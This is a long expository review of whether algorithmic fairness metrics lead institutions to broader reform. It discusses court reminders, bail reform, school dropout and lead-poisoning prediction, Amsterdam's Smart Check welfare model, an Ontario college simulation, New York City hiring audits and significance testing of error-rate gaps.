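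Reminders can also narrow the difference between groups, as Green's relational response requires. In New York, texts reduced missed appearances by 12.5 percentage points among people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 6.4 points among everyone else. Fishbane and colleagues' relative reductions imply starting rates of about 46 and 34 percent, so the gap between poorer and richer neighbourhoods would have fallen from around 13 points to 7. This analysis was exploratory, and the new form's effects didn't differ significantly by wealth.

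The reminders did not similarly narrow the racial gap. Missed appearances ranged from 34 percent in the neighbourhoods with the fewest Black and Hispanic residents to 53 percent in those with the most, but the reminders were about equally effective in both. People in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were also less likely to give the police a phone number, which they needed to receive the texts. A city that relied on texts alone might therefore reduce missed appearances in every group and still widen the racial gap.

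The New York study began with a guess about human error, not with a fairness metric. Fishbane and colleagues then asked why so few courts had made the same guess. In an online experiment, 43 percent of participants preferred reminders or clearer forms to stiffer penalties for people who miss court. For other lapses, such as missing a doctor's appointment, the average was 65 percent. In another experiment, some participants first wrote down one reason why a person might miss court by accident. Of these, 82 percent preferred reminders or clearer forms, compared with 63 percent of those who hadn't done the exercise. Mitchell and colleagues hope that fairness metrics will make people think more creatively about their options, but in this experiment a one-line writing exercise was enough to do that.

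### What happened when states cut back money bail?

Under money bail, defendants who can't pay stay in jail. On one day in October 2012, researchers counted 1,547 people in New Jersey's jails, 12 percent of the total, who were there because they could not post $2,500 or less. New Jersey Courts describes that count as a key catalyst for the state's reform, which took effect on 1 January 2017. The count wasn't a fairness metric, because it didn't compare groups.

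New Jersey's reform almost eliminated money bail. In 2018, judges ordered only 102 of 44,383 eligible defendants to post it, according to Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?*, and 90 of those had already broken their release conditions. The state also adopted the PSA, set up a monitoring programme, put time limits on cases, and let judges detain people without bail. Mitchell and colleagues cite New Jersey as an example of a wider decision space, but the reform introduced a prediction tool and changed what judges could do at the same time, so nobody can tell from the overall results how much the tool contributed.

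Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, compared outcomes after the reform with those predicted from earlier trends. Police made fewer arrests for the least serious offences and more often gave people a summons instead of taking them to jail. Defendants spent less time in jail in the month after arrest. Some of these changes had little to do with risk scores. The average time jailed defendants waited for a first hearing fell from 5.7 days before the reform to 1.2 days afterwards.

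The number of people in New Jersey jails awaiting trial fell 44 percent, from 8,899 in 2015 to 4,976 in 2019, according to Evidence for Action's *Myth Busted* (2026). The resulting increase in missed hearings and new crime seems to have been small. Law360 reports that between 2014 and 2017 the court appearance rate fell from 92.7 to 89.4 percent, and the share of released defendants charged with a new indictable offence, the state's equivalent of a felony, rose from 12.7 to 13.7 percent.

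Those are before-and-after figures, so other changes in the state could have affected them. Jahn, Simes and Jay (2024), in *Evaluating Firearm Violence After New Jersey's Cash Bail Reform*, used a stronger method, synthetic control. They compared gun violence in New Jersey with that in a "synthetic New Jersey" built from data on places without bail reform. They found no increase in gun violence, as Drexel University's *New Jersey’s Cash Bail Reform Reduced Incarceration Without Increasing Gun Violence* reports.

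Later figures look worse but are harder to interpret. According to New Jersey Courts, about 20 percent of people released in 2020, 2021 and 2022 faced a new indictable charge, as did 17.6 percent of those released in 2023. The pandemic had stopped jury trials. Courts finished 78 percent of cases from 2017 by the end of the following October, but only about half of those from 2020 onwards, and defendants who wait longer for trial have more time to be arrested again. The state had also begun to erase more records of minor cases, which removed many low-risk people from the data and raised the rate among those who remained.

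#### Who benefited?

WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform. Their conclusion?* reports that Black people made up 54 percent of New Jersey's jail population both before bail reform and two years after it. The share rose to 60 percent in 2021 and fell to 55.9 percent by 2024, according to New Jersey Courts. Black people make up about 15 percent of the state's residents.

*Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness in Pretrial Systems?* (2024), by Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues, reports an analysis of nearly 900,000 arrests from 2014 to 2017 by researchers at MDRC, a non-profit research organisation. After the reform, both Black and white people were more likely to get a summons and left jail sooner, but the larger disparities between them did not shrink meaningfully. The largest were in arrests and initial jail bookings, which happen before the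 first hearing, where a judge sets the conditions of release. Racial equity wasn't an explicit goal of the reform.

Whether disparity fell depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose that 600 of every 100,000 Black residents and 100 of every 100,000 other residents are in jail, and a reform cuts both rates by 44 percent, to 336 and 56. Black residents are still six times as likely to be in jail, so the ratio has not changed. But the difference between the rates has fallen from 500 to 280 per 100,000, because the reform lowered the rate by 264 for Black residents and by 44 for other residents. An advocate of Green's structural response would count that as progress, but someone who thinks the ratio itself is the injustice would not.

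Massachusetts had a more lopsided result. Its 2017 reforms required judges to consider what a defendant could afford when setting bail. The number of white people in pretrial detention then fell by 40 percent and the number of Black people by 3.1 percent, according to Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*. Researchers at Harvard Kennedy School tried to explain the difference, but noted that fewer criminal cases may account for some of the decline. Here a comparison between groups did prompt an investigation, but only after the reform. The comparison showed that a change outside the predictive model was also insufficient, which is a different use from the one Mitchell and colleagues emphasise.

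#### New York and Illinois

New York ended bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the Data Collaborative for Justice followed the people affected for 50 months and found that ending bail substantially reduced reoffending in New York City. If this is right, detaining those defendants had been making the city less safe, and a more accurate prediction of their risk on release would not have shown this.

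Illinois went further and abolished money bail in September 2023. After the first year, researchers at Loyola University Chicago reported that jail populations had fallen and that warrants for missed court dates had not become more common. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one year, and a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the synthetic control study in New Jersey.

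Ending money bail doesn't end the need to predict. In the first half of 2025, New Jersey judges granted 3,880 of the 7,909 requests for detention without bail that they or prosecutors had resolved, according to New Jersey Courts. The reform is a structural response for most defendants, but it is close to the reverse for the minority held this way, because they can't pay for their release and a wrong prediction may harm them more than before.

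These reforms are also easy to undo. MDRC's *Promising Strategies for Reforming Pretrial Justice Systems* describes their results as generally positive, with no substantial harm to court attendance or public safety. But it warns that politicians may reverse them when crime rises, even if there is little evidence that the reforms caused the increase.

### When does help do more good than better prediction?

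Court reminders are cheap enough for a county to send to everyone. Tutoring and job programmes cost far more, so an institution has to choose who gets them, and a model may help it choose. The institution then has to decide whether to spend any extra money on the model or on the services themselves.

Suppose that 200 of a school district's 1,000 pupils will drop out unless they get help. The district can tutor 100 pupils, and half of the tutored pupils who would otherwise drop out stay in school. Of the 100 pupils with the highest risk scores, 60 would drop out without help.

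| | Would-be dropouts who get tutoring | Kept in school |
|---|---|---|
| Current programme | 60 | 30 |
| Better model (70 of the top 100 would drop out) | 70 | 35 |
| 50 more places (20 of the next 50 would drop out) | 80 | 40 |
| Better tutoring (works for two-thirds) | 60 | 40 |

Adding places keeps twice as many extra pupils in school as improving the model, but it may not be the best use of money. If the better model costs $5,000 and the added places cost $50,000, the district pays $1,000 per extra pupil kept in school with the model and $5,000 per extra pupil with the places.

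In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2024) derives mathematical conditions under which expanding access to a programme improves welfare more than improving predictions. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, extend the analysis to programmes that aim to reach the people in greatest need. They use a prediction-access ratio, which compares the gain from a small increase in capacity with the gain from a small improvement in the model. They find that better prediction is most valuable, relative to expanding access, when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything about who is in need. Most real models lie between these extremes, where a programme with few places will often gain more by adding places. They apply the method to long-term unemployment in Germany.

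This work comes closer than most fairness metrics to formally showing, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, that changing the predictions isn't enough. In the school example, even with a perfect model, the programme could help only 100 of the 200 pupils who need it, because it has only 100 places. Better prediction therefore can't raise the true positive rate above 50 percent. A fairness metric could easily fail to show this limit. If the current programme reaches 30 percent of would-be dropouts in every racial group, it satisfies equal opportunity even though 140 of the 200 get no help.

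#### Wisconsin's warning system

For about a decade, Wisconsin has given schools a score for each pupil's risk of not graduating. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe, 2023) found that the scores ranked pupils accurately. To test whether they also helped pupils graduate, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories, who were alike in most respects but had different labels. A higher-risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

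They also asked whether schools needed individual scores. Dropping out is so concentrated in certain schools and districts that a programme could direct help almost as efficiently by looking only at pupils' surroundings as by using individual scores. This would be true even if the individual predictions were very accurate and an effective treatment existed.

Their argument is based on comparing two ways of allocating help, not on a gap in error rates. The comparison suggests that the state might do better to support whole schools than to label pupils within them. Whole-school support has a drawback too, since some of it goes to pupils who would have graduated anyway. But false positives matter less here than in court, because an extra tutoring session does little harm compared with an unnecessary spell in jail.

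Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) generalise the point in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. In their model, allocating by individual predictions works better than allocating by the averages of schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods only when those units differ little from one another and the budget is large.

An invented example shows why inequality matters. Two schools have 500 pupils each, and 225 of the 1,000 pupils would drop out. The district can afford either 150 tutoring places, or 100 places and a model for assigning them. With the model, 60 of the 100 places would go to pupils who would drop out.

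| | 150 places, no model | 100 places and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be dropouts spread evenly across the schools | 34 reached | 60 reached |
| All would-be dropouts in one school | 68 reached | 60 reached |

Without a model, the district fills the places at random, from both schools if they are alike and from the worse-off school if they are very unequal. The model is well worth its price when the schools are alike, because knowing which one a pupil attends is useless. When they are very unequal, knowing the school already gives the district most of the information, and it should spend the money on tutoring instead. A larger district could spread the cost of the model over many more places, making it more attractive.

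Large differences in base rates between groups make it harder for a model to satisfy several fairness criteria at once. They can also make the model less necessary, but only when the institution may lawfully act on them, as a district does when it sends more tutors to a struggling school. A court can't decide whom to detain by neighbourhood.

#### Finding lead before it harms a child

Prediction can also make prevention possible. Childhood lead poisoning often comes from old paint, and the damage is largely irreversible. Health departments have usually inspected a home only after a blood test showed that a child there had been exposed. *Predictive Modeling for Public Health* (2015) describes a model that Eric Potash, one of the review's five authors, worked on with colleagues and Chicago's health department. It uses records such as past blood tests, home inspections and the age of buildings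 to estimate which children are at risk. If the prediction is made early in a child's life, an inspector can visit before the child swallows any paint.

Suppose that a city has 10,000 homes with infants, 400 of them have a lead hazard, and inspectors can visit 500. If they choose homes at random, they will find about 20 hazards. If they instead visit the 500 homes that a model ranks highest, and 15 percent of those have a hazard, they will find 75. Finding that many at random would take about 1,875 visits, or 1,375 more. The model helps this much because hazards are rare, visits are expensive, and waiting for better information means waiting until a child is ill.

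In a 2020 validation study, Potash and colleagues found that a machine learning model identified children who later had raised lead levels more accurately than a simpler regression did. The study measured prediction, so a trial would still be needed to test whether early inspections prevent poisoning. Inspections also help only if someone then removes the lead paint. A city with enough money could treat every old building without the model.

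The health department's existing procedure used children's blood to detect hazards in their homes, which would have been wrong even if it had harmed every group equally. Here too, the reason for acting did not depend on a gap between groups.

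## Do fairness metrics lead to wider reform or distract from it?

Mitchell and colleagues hope that measuring fairness will lead people to consider changes beyond prediction. Their critics expect institutions to adjust the metric and change nothing else. Both are claims about how people behave, so the best evidence is what institutions did after measuring fairness.

### The case that metrics distract

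Mitchell and colleagues were responding to two 2018 papers when they conceded that metrics can keep attention on the decision procedure. One was by Green and Hu, and the other was *Beyond Legitimation*, by Ochigame and colleagues.

For example, suppose a county learns that its pretrial tool wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless Black defendants and 20 percent of harmless white ones. Analysts adjust the cut-offs until both figures are 25 percent, and the county announces that the tool is fair. Nobody has asked why the county jails so many people before trial, or why they wait so long for a hearing. Anyone who raises those questions later will have to argue against a tool the county has already called fair.

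In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticize abstraction, the engineer's habit of treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs. Abstraction makes software easier to build but leaves out the people who act on the outputs, an omission they call the framing trap. They also describe a solutionism trap, which is failing to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology.

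Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky's pretrial risk assessments, cited in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), shows what the framing trap can hide. White defendants benefited more from the assessments than Black defendants did, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within a county, the two groups benefited about equally.

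Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges raise the release rate for each group by 20 percentage points. A city has 500 of each, and its judges raise both rates by 5 points. Across both places, the release rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants. An audit of the tool's error rates would not show that this gap comes from the difference between the county's judges and the city's.

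Narayanan, a computer scientist, calls it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes decisions. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime he might commit, or to using a score that he cannot understand or challenge. A metric that compares groups does not measure either problem, because both would remain even if the tool treated every group alike.

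Narayanan's strongest example is hiring software. Some products score applicants on a recorded video interview, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that these products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists added a bookshelf to the background of a video, one product gave the same applicant a much higher score.

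A hiring tool that scored applicants at random would pass many bias audits, since on average it would select every group at the same rate. It would still waste applicants' time and reject good ones for no reason. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people. An audit of one product misses this because it compares only the people who had to use that product.

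He also argues that some disputes about disparity are political. In 2016, reporters found that Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in some neighbourhoods, and that the share of white residents living in them was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks people should decide through public debate how far a company should make up for a history of segregation. A researcher can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer, but people who never accepted that answer will resist it.

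### The case that metrics help

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) set out the opposing case in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. They accept that computing cannot solve social problems alone, and describe four ways it can support people who are trying to:

- As a **diagnostic**, it measures a problem, such as a gap in error rates.
- As a **formalizer**, it makes an institution write down what it is trying to achieve, which gives others something to dispute.
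- As **rebuttal**, it shows that a technical fix cannot deliver what its supporters promise. The impossibility theorems are an example.
- As **synecdoche**, where a part stands for the whole, it draws attention to an old problem through a new case. COMPAS did this for racial disparities in American courts.

Solon Barocas co-wrote both this paper and the review, which make similar arguments. The review's central claim is a form of rebuttal, and its reply to critics relies on the formalizer role. If a court has to state how many harmless people it would detain to prevent one violent crime, voters can object to that number more easily than to a judge's unstated sense of the right balance.

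Narayanan accepts part of this. He says bias is easier to measure in a central, automated system than in thousands of scattered human decisions, and that campaigners have used the measurements to draw attention to vulnerable people. He also wants more of some kinds of quantification. In a study he cites, Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. The study measured harm without comparing any groups, and its result supports a much larger reform than changing a threshold.

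Narayanan's view of fairness metrics is also close to the review's. In the textbook he wrote with Barocas and Moritz Hardt, the three treat all such metrics as "at best diagnostics", which may reveal that a whole decision system discriminates, and say that nobody should treat a metric as a constraint to satisfy. Mitchell and colleagues likewise begin their claim with "At best" and want the metrics to point beyond the model.

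The two differ mainly about how well this has worked. Mitchell and colleagues saw an opportunity in 2021. Looking back over about a decade, Narayanan thinks the movement for algorithmic fairness has prevented little harm. He credits it with some successes, including changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a risk tool used by British police, and Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener biased against women. Each case required public scrutiny, and each remedy changed or removed a model.

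"Never constraints" also seems too strong. Rodolfa and colleagues' adjusted programmes reached people in need at similar rates in every group, with almost no loss of accuracy. If a city has only 100 places in a housing programme, using a metric to allocate them may do some good while the city looks for money to add more, but there is a risk that the city will then stop looking.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

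Amsterdam made one of the most thorough attempts to build a fair model. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant, or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace that first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more applications with real errors. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over that scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using interviews and city records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years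 trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and the results.

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. It labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if it scored above 0.56. The model was therefore predicting investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

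#### Choosing a metric

Lighthouse Reports calculated four metrics for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

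The first three metrics make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth makes it look biased against Dutch applicants. The metrics conflict for the same reason as in the COMPAS dispute. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it saw needless investigations as a burden that every group should bear equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this metric measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

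A drawback of this choice is that groups with equal false positive shares can have different false positive rates, because the share equals the rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. With these base rates, lowering the non-Dutch share to 13.7 percent would equalize the burden averaged over each whole group, but the false positive rate would still be 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in everything correctly would therefore still be more likely to face an investigation.

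#### Correcting the model

In 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few institutions do before introducing a model. It found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

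To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 40 of 100 Western files and 60 of 100 non-Western files. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 problem files. The clean files get the opposite adjustment, so each group still adds up to 100. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat traits associated with nationality as signs of a problem.

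On the test data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western nationals. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did an existing gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked. The theorems limit how close an imperfect model can come to meeting every criterion, but they don't mean that narrowing one gap must always widen another. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it says that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. A more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once, but reweighting doesn't give a model any new information about who has made an error.

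Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. No list of metrics can cover every combination, and error rates are less reliable for smaller groups.

#### The pilot

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Accounts differ on when the pilot ran between March and August 2023, and on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's list of public algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer checked each application the model flagged before any full investigation. The city wrote the entry before the results were in, and also stated there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost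 all sensitive characteristics.

The pilot did not confirm this. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems.

The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people on welfare. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

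Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. A longer pilot might have shown whether the difference was due to chance, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, says the team wanted about another 12 months. But the city could not show that the model was fair, and a longer pilot would have put more real applicants at risk of being wrongly flagged.

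Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

Measurement therefore led to changes in the model and then helped to end its use. It probably wasn't the only reason the model was dropped, since a model that leads to more investigations without finding more errors isn't worth keeping, even if it is fair.

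#### What replaced it

Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's own tests had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

There were signs of wider change, though. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, said the city would reduce fines and stop treating people who make small mistakes as fraudsters. The city also planned to treat welfare applications as requests for help, after years of emphasizing checks on whether applicants were entitled to welfare.

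The same letter announced a trial of random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would reduce the problem of selective labels, because the city would also see errors by people whom caseworkers don't suspect. They might show, for example, that men and women make errors equally often even though caseworkers refer more women.

None of this clearly came from Smart Check, which the letter doesn't mention. The council had asked for action after an anonymous message alleged racism in the welfare department, and the city had published its plan for a more trusting welfare policy the same month the pilot ended. The wider institution began to change, but the available record doesn't connect this to a fairness metric.

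The result did not turn the city against algorithms in general. In an October 2023 letter, the executive had written that it knew algorithms could be biased but did not favour a ban (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Its examples of useful applications included a car that scans number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. The city had also written a *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, one of several guides that Dutch public bodies produced in response to concern about discrimination, according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) from Eindhoven University of Technology (TUe).

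#### The people who objected first

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project long before these results. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council persuaded them to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

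Its members could see what they wanted to change without a metric. Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, says they had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants. De Zwart suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

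That last idea changes the purpose of the prediction. If such a model wrongly selected someone, the person might receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. Comparing Smart Check's error rates would not have led the city to this option, because every such comparison starts from the goal of finding improper claims.

### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

Amsterdam built its own model and could retrain it. Many institutions buy one from a company that won't let them see or change how it works, so they can adjust only its scores.

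In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test what such adjustments can achieve. The college uses predictions made at enrolment to decide which students its advisers should contact. McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the real system, so they trained a similar model on the same data and treated it as a black box. They then applied six published methods, or adaptations of them, to 42,138 students whose records they had kept for testing. Each method adjusted for one characteristic at a time.

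A struggling student whom the model predicts will succeed never appears on an adviser's list. Before any adjustment, the model missed 56 percent of struggling women and 41 percent of struggling men, and 56 percent of struggling international students and 44 percent of struggling domestic students.

| Adjustment | Predictions changed for age / gender / residency | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair: one new cut-off for everyone | 1,189 / 942 / 942 | Struggling domestic students missed: 44% → 50% |
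| Decoupled classifiers: separate recalibration for each group | 23 / 0 / 0 | Almost none |
| Reject option: changes borderline predictions according to group | 1,693 / 1,688 / 1,141 | Gap in predicted success between international and domestic students: 16 → 21 points |
| Bias scores: reverses predictions that seem most biased | 0 / 4,842 / 76 | Struggling women missed: 56% → 84%; struggling men: 41% → 73% |
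| Bias mitigation: replaces some predictions in the smallest group | 86 / 0 / 706 | Struggling international students missed: 56% → 77% |
| Group-balanced prediction: separate cut-offs that aim to flag half of each group | 14,326 / 14,329 / 15,485 | Half of the international students who would succeed are flagged |

The last method came closest to demographic parity, but a college can't use a list that includes half its students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term.

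The bias-scores method is the clearest example of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, in which the metrics improve while students' burdens stay the same or get worse. The goal was to bring true positive rates for the gender groups within 5 points of each other. Women and men already differed by only 3.5 points. Only students of unknown gender were outside the limit, and the test data included just 42 of them. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded and that the model had wrongly flagged six of those 18. To close that gap, the method changed 4,842 predictions, mostly by moving students off the advisers' lists.

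A college that compared only the gaps would have seen improvement everywhere. The gap between women and men in the share of struggling students missed also fell, from about 16 points to 10. But both shares had risen sharply, which can't be seen from the difference between them.

Two methods widened the residency gap because these versions of them treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of domestic students. When McConvey and colleagues set the reject-option method to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap fell to 9 points, but the college would then have missed half of the struggling domestic students instead of 44 percent.

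It is not obvious which group needed a correction. McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged because the model more often predicts that they will succeed. But that prediction hurts struggling students if it means they miss a helpful call from an adviser, and benefits them if the call would mainly make them feel that they don't belong. The college would have to find out how the calls affect students before it could decide which way to adjust the scores.

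This was a simulation, so it changed only predictions. It is good evidence that an institution can improve its metrics while serving students worse, but not that any college has done so. The researchers discovered the harm by measuring error rates for each group, and they used those results to argue for better contracts with vendors, student influence over fairness criteria, and enough advising capacity for the number of students flagged. Mitchell and colleagues had a similar use in mind, although here researchers made the argument rather than the college.

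### New York City's hiring audits

According to Lighthouse Reports, New York City has barred employers since July 2023 from screening people with AI unless the tool has had a bias audit. The law, Local Law 144, requires an independent auditor to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

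The law doesn't require a test of whether the tool predicts job performance, and a tool that chose people by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Narayanan's objection to bias audits therefore applies to the design of this law.

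For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the others may not have broken it. An employer that dislikes its audit can stop using the tool in New York or conclude that the law doesn't cover it, and outsiders can't tell which employers have done so.

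Most of these employers had published no measurements under the law. Some may have privately changed or dropped a tool, but there is little sign that the audits led any of them to reconsider how they hire. The early record is better evidence of a weak disclosure rule than of how employers respond when they learn that their tools are biased.

### Did measurement delay deeper reform?

The critics' most serious charge is that small improvements postpone larger ones. Narayanan says many scholars assert or imply this, but that it is "hard to test empirically". He is unsure whether the push for fairness in areas such as hiring has made matters worse or merely been ineffective.

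To test whether fairness metrics lead to wider reform or distract from it, a researcher would need to know what an institution would have done without the metric. Comparing institutions that measured fairness with others that didn't is a poor substitute, because those that choose to measure probably differed to begin with. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model after journalists did the testing. Amsterdam ran its own tests and also ended up without a model. The two cases suggest that somebody had to measure fairness, but they are little evidence of what either city would otherwise have done for people on welfare.

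Timing also makes this question hard to answer. The dispute over COMPAS, which began in 2016, first led to years of work on definitions, which the critics could count as delay. But the dispute also helped prompt Barabas and colleagues' proposal to study interventions, and later Green's. If a court adopts one of these ideas in 2030, it will be hard to say whether the dispute sped up the reform or delayed it.

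Whether fairness metrics lead to wider reform also depends on who measures fairness and what they can change. The developer of the health-care algorithm could choose a new outcome to predict but couldn't give patients time off work or transport to a clinic.

A record of officials rejecting a reform because a metric looked good would be better evidence of delay, and Amsterdam's case comes closest. The Participation Council asked the city to stop the project in March 2022, and the first test found serious bias that spring. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. After the reweighting, de Koning told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Passing the test allowed the project to continue, which exposed nearly 1,600 applicants to a model that turned out to work badly.

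It is much less clear that this delayed anything better. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalls a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. But the city might just as easily have spent it on more investigators, or on a model that nobody tested for bias.

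## How should a practitioner use the metrics?

Suppose an American company that lends to small businesses wants to replace its loan officers' judgement with a model. It tests the model on past borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have approved 300 of the 500 white owners, a true positive rate of 60 percent, and 24 of the 48 Black owners, a rate of 50 percent. The lender has to decide what, if anything, to do about this 10-point gap.

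### Is the gap real?

With only 48 Black owners in the test, chance could have produced some or all of the gap. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/48) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about −5 to 25 points. The model might slightly favour Black owners, or it might miss them far more often than white owners. If the lender had tested ten times as many borrowers and found the same rates, the interval would run from 5 to 15 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

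Testing more white owners would hardly help, because over 90 percent of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the 48 Black owners. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the lender would need about 315 Black borrowers who repaid.

A fixed cut-off does not solve the problem, because a single decision can change the result. American employers often use a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate as worrying if it is below 80 percent of another group's. If the lender applied this rule to its true positive rates, the ratio would be 83 percent and the model would pass. If the model had approved one fewer Black owner, the ratio would be just under 80 percent and the model would fail.

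The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends statistical tests instead of such cut-offs. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The auditor counts the approvals and refusals in each group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor can use a formula like the one above. If any count is lower, as with the 24 approvals and 24 refusals here, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. By default, this test starts by treating every possible approval rate as equally likely, then updates on the data.

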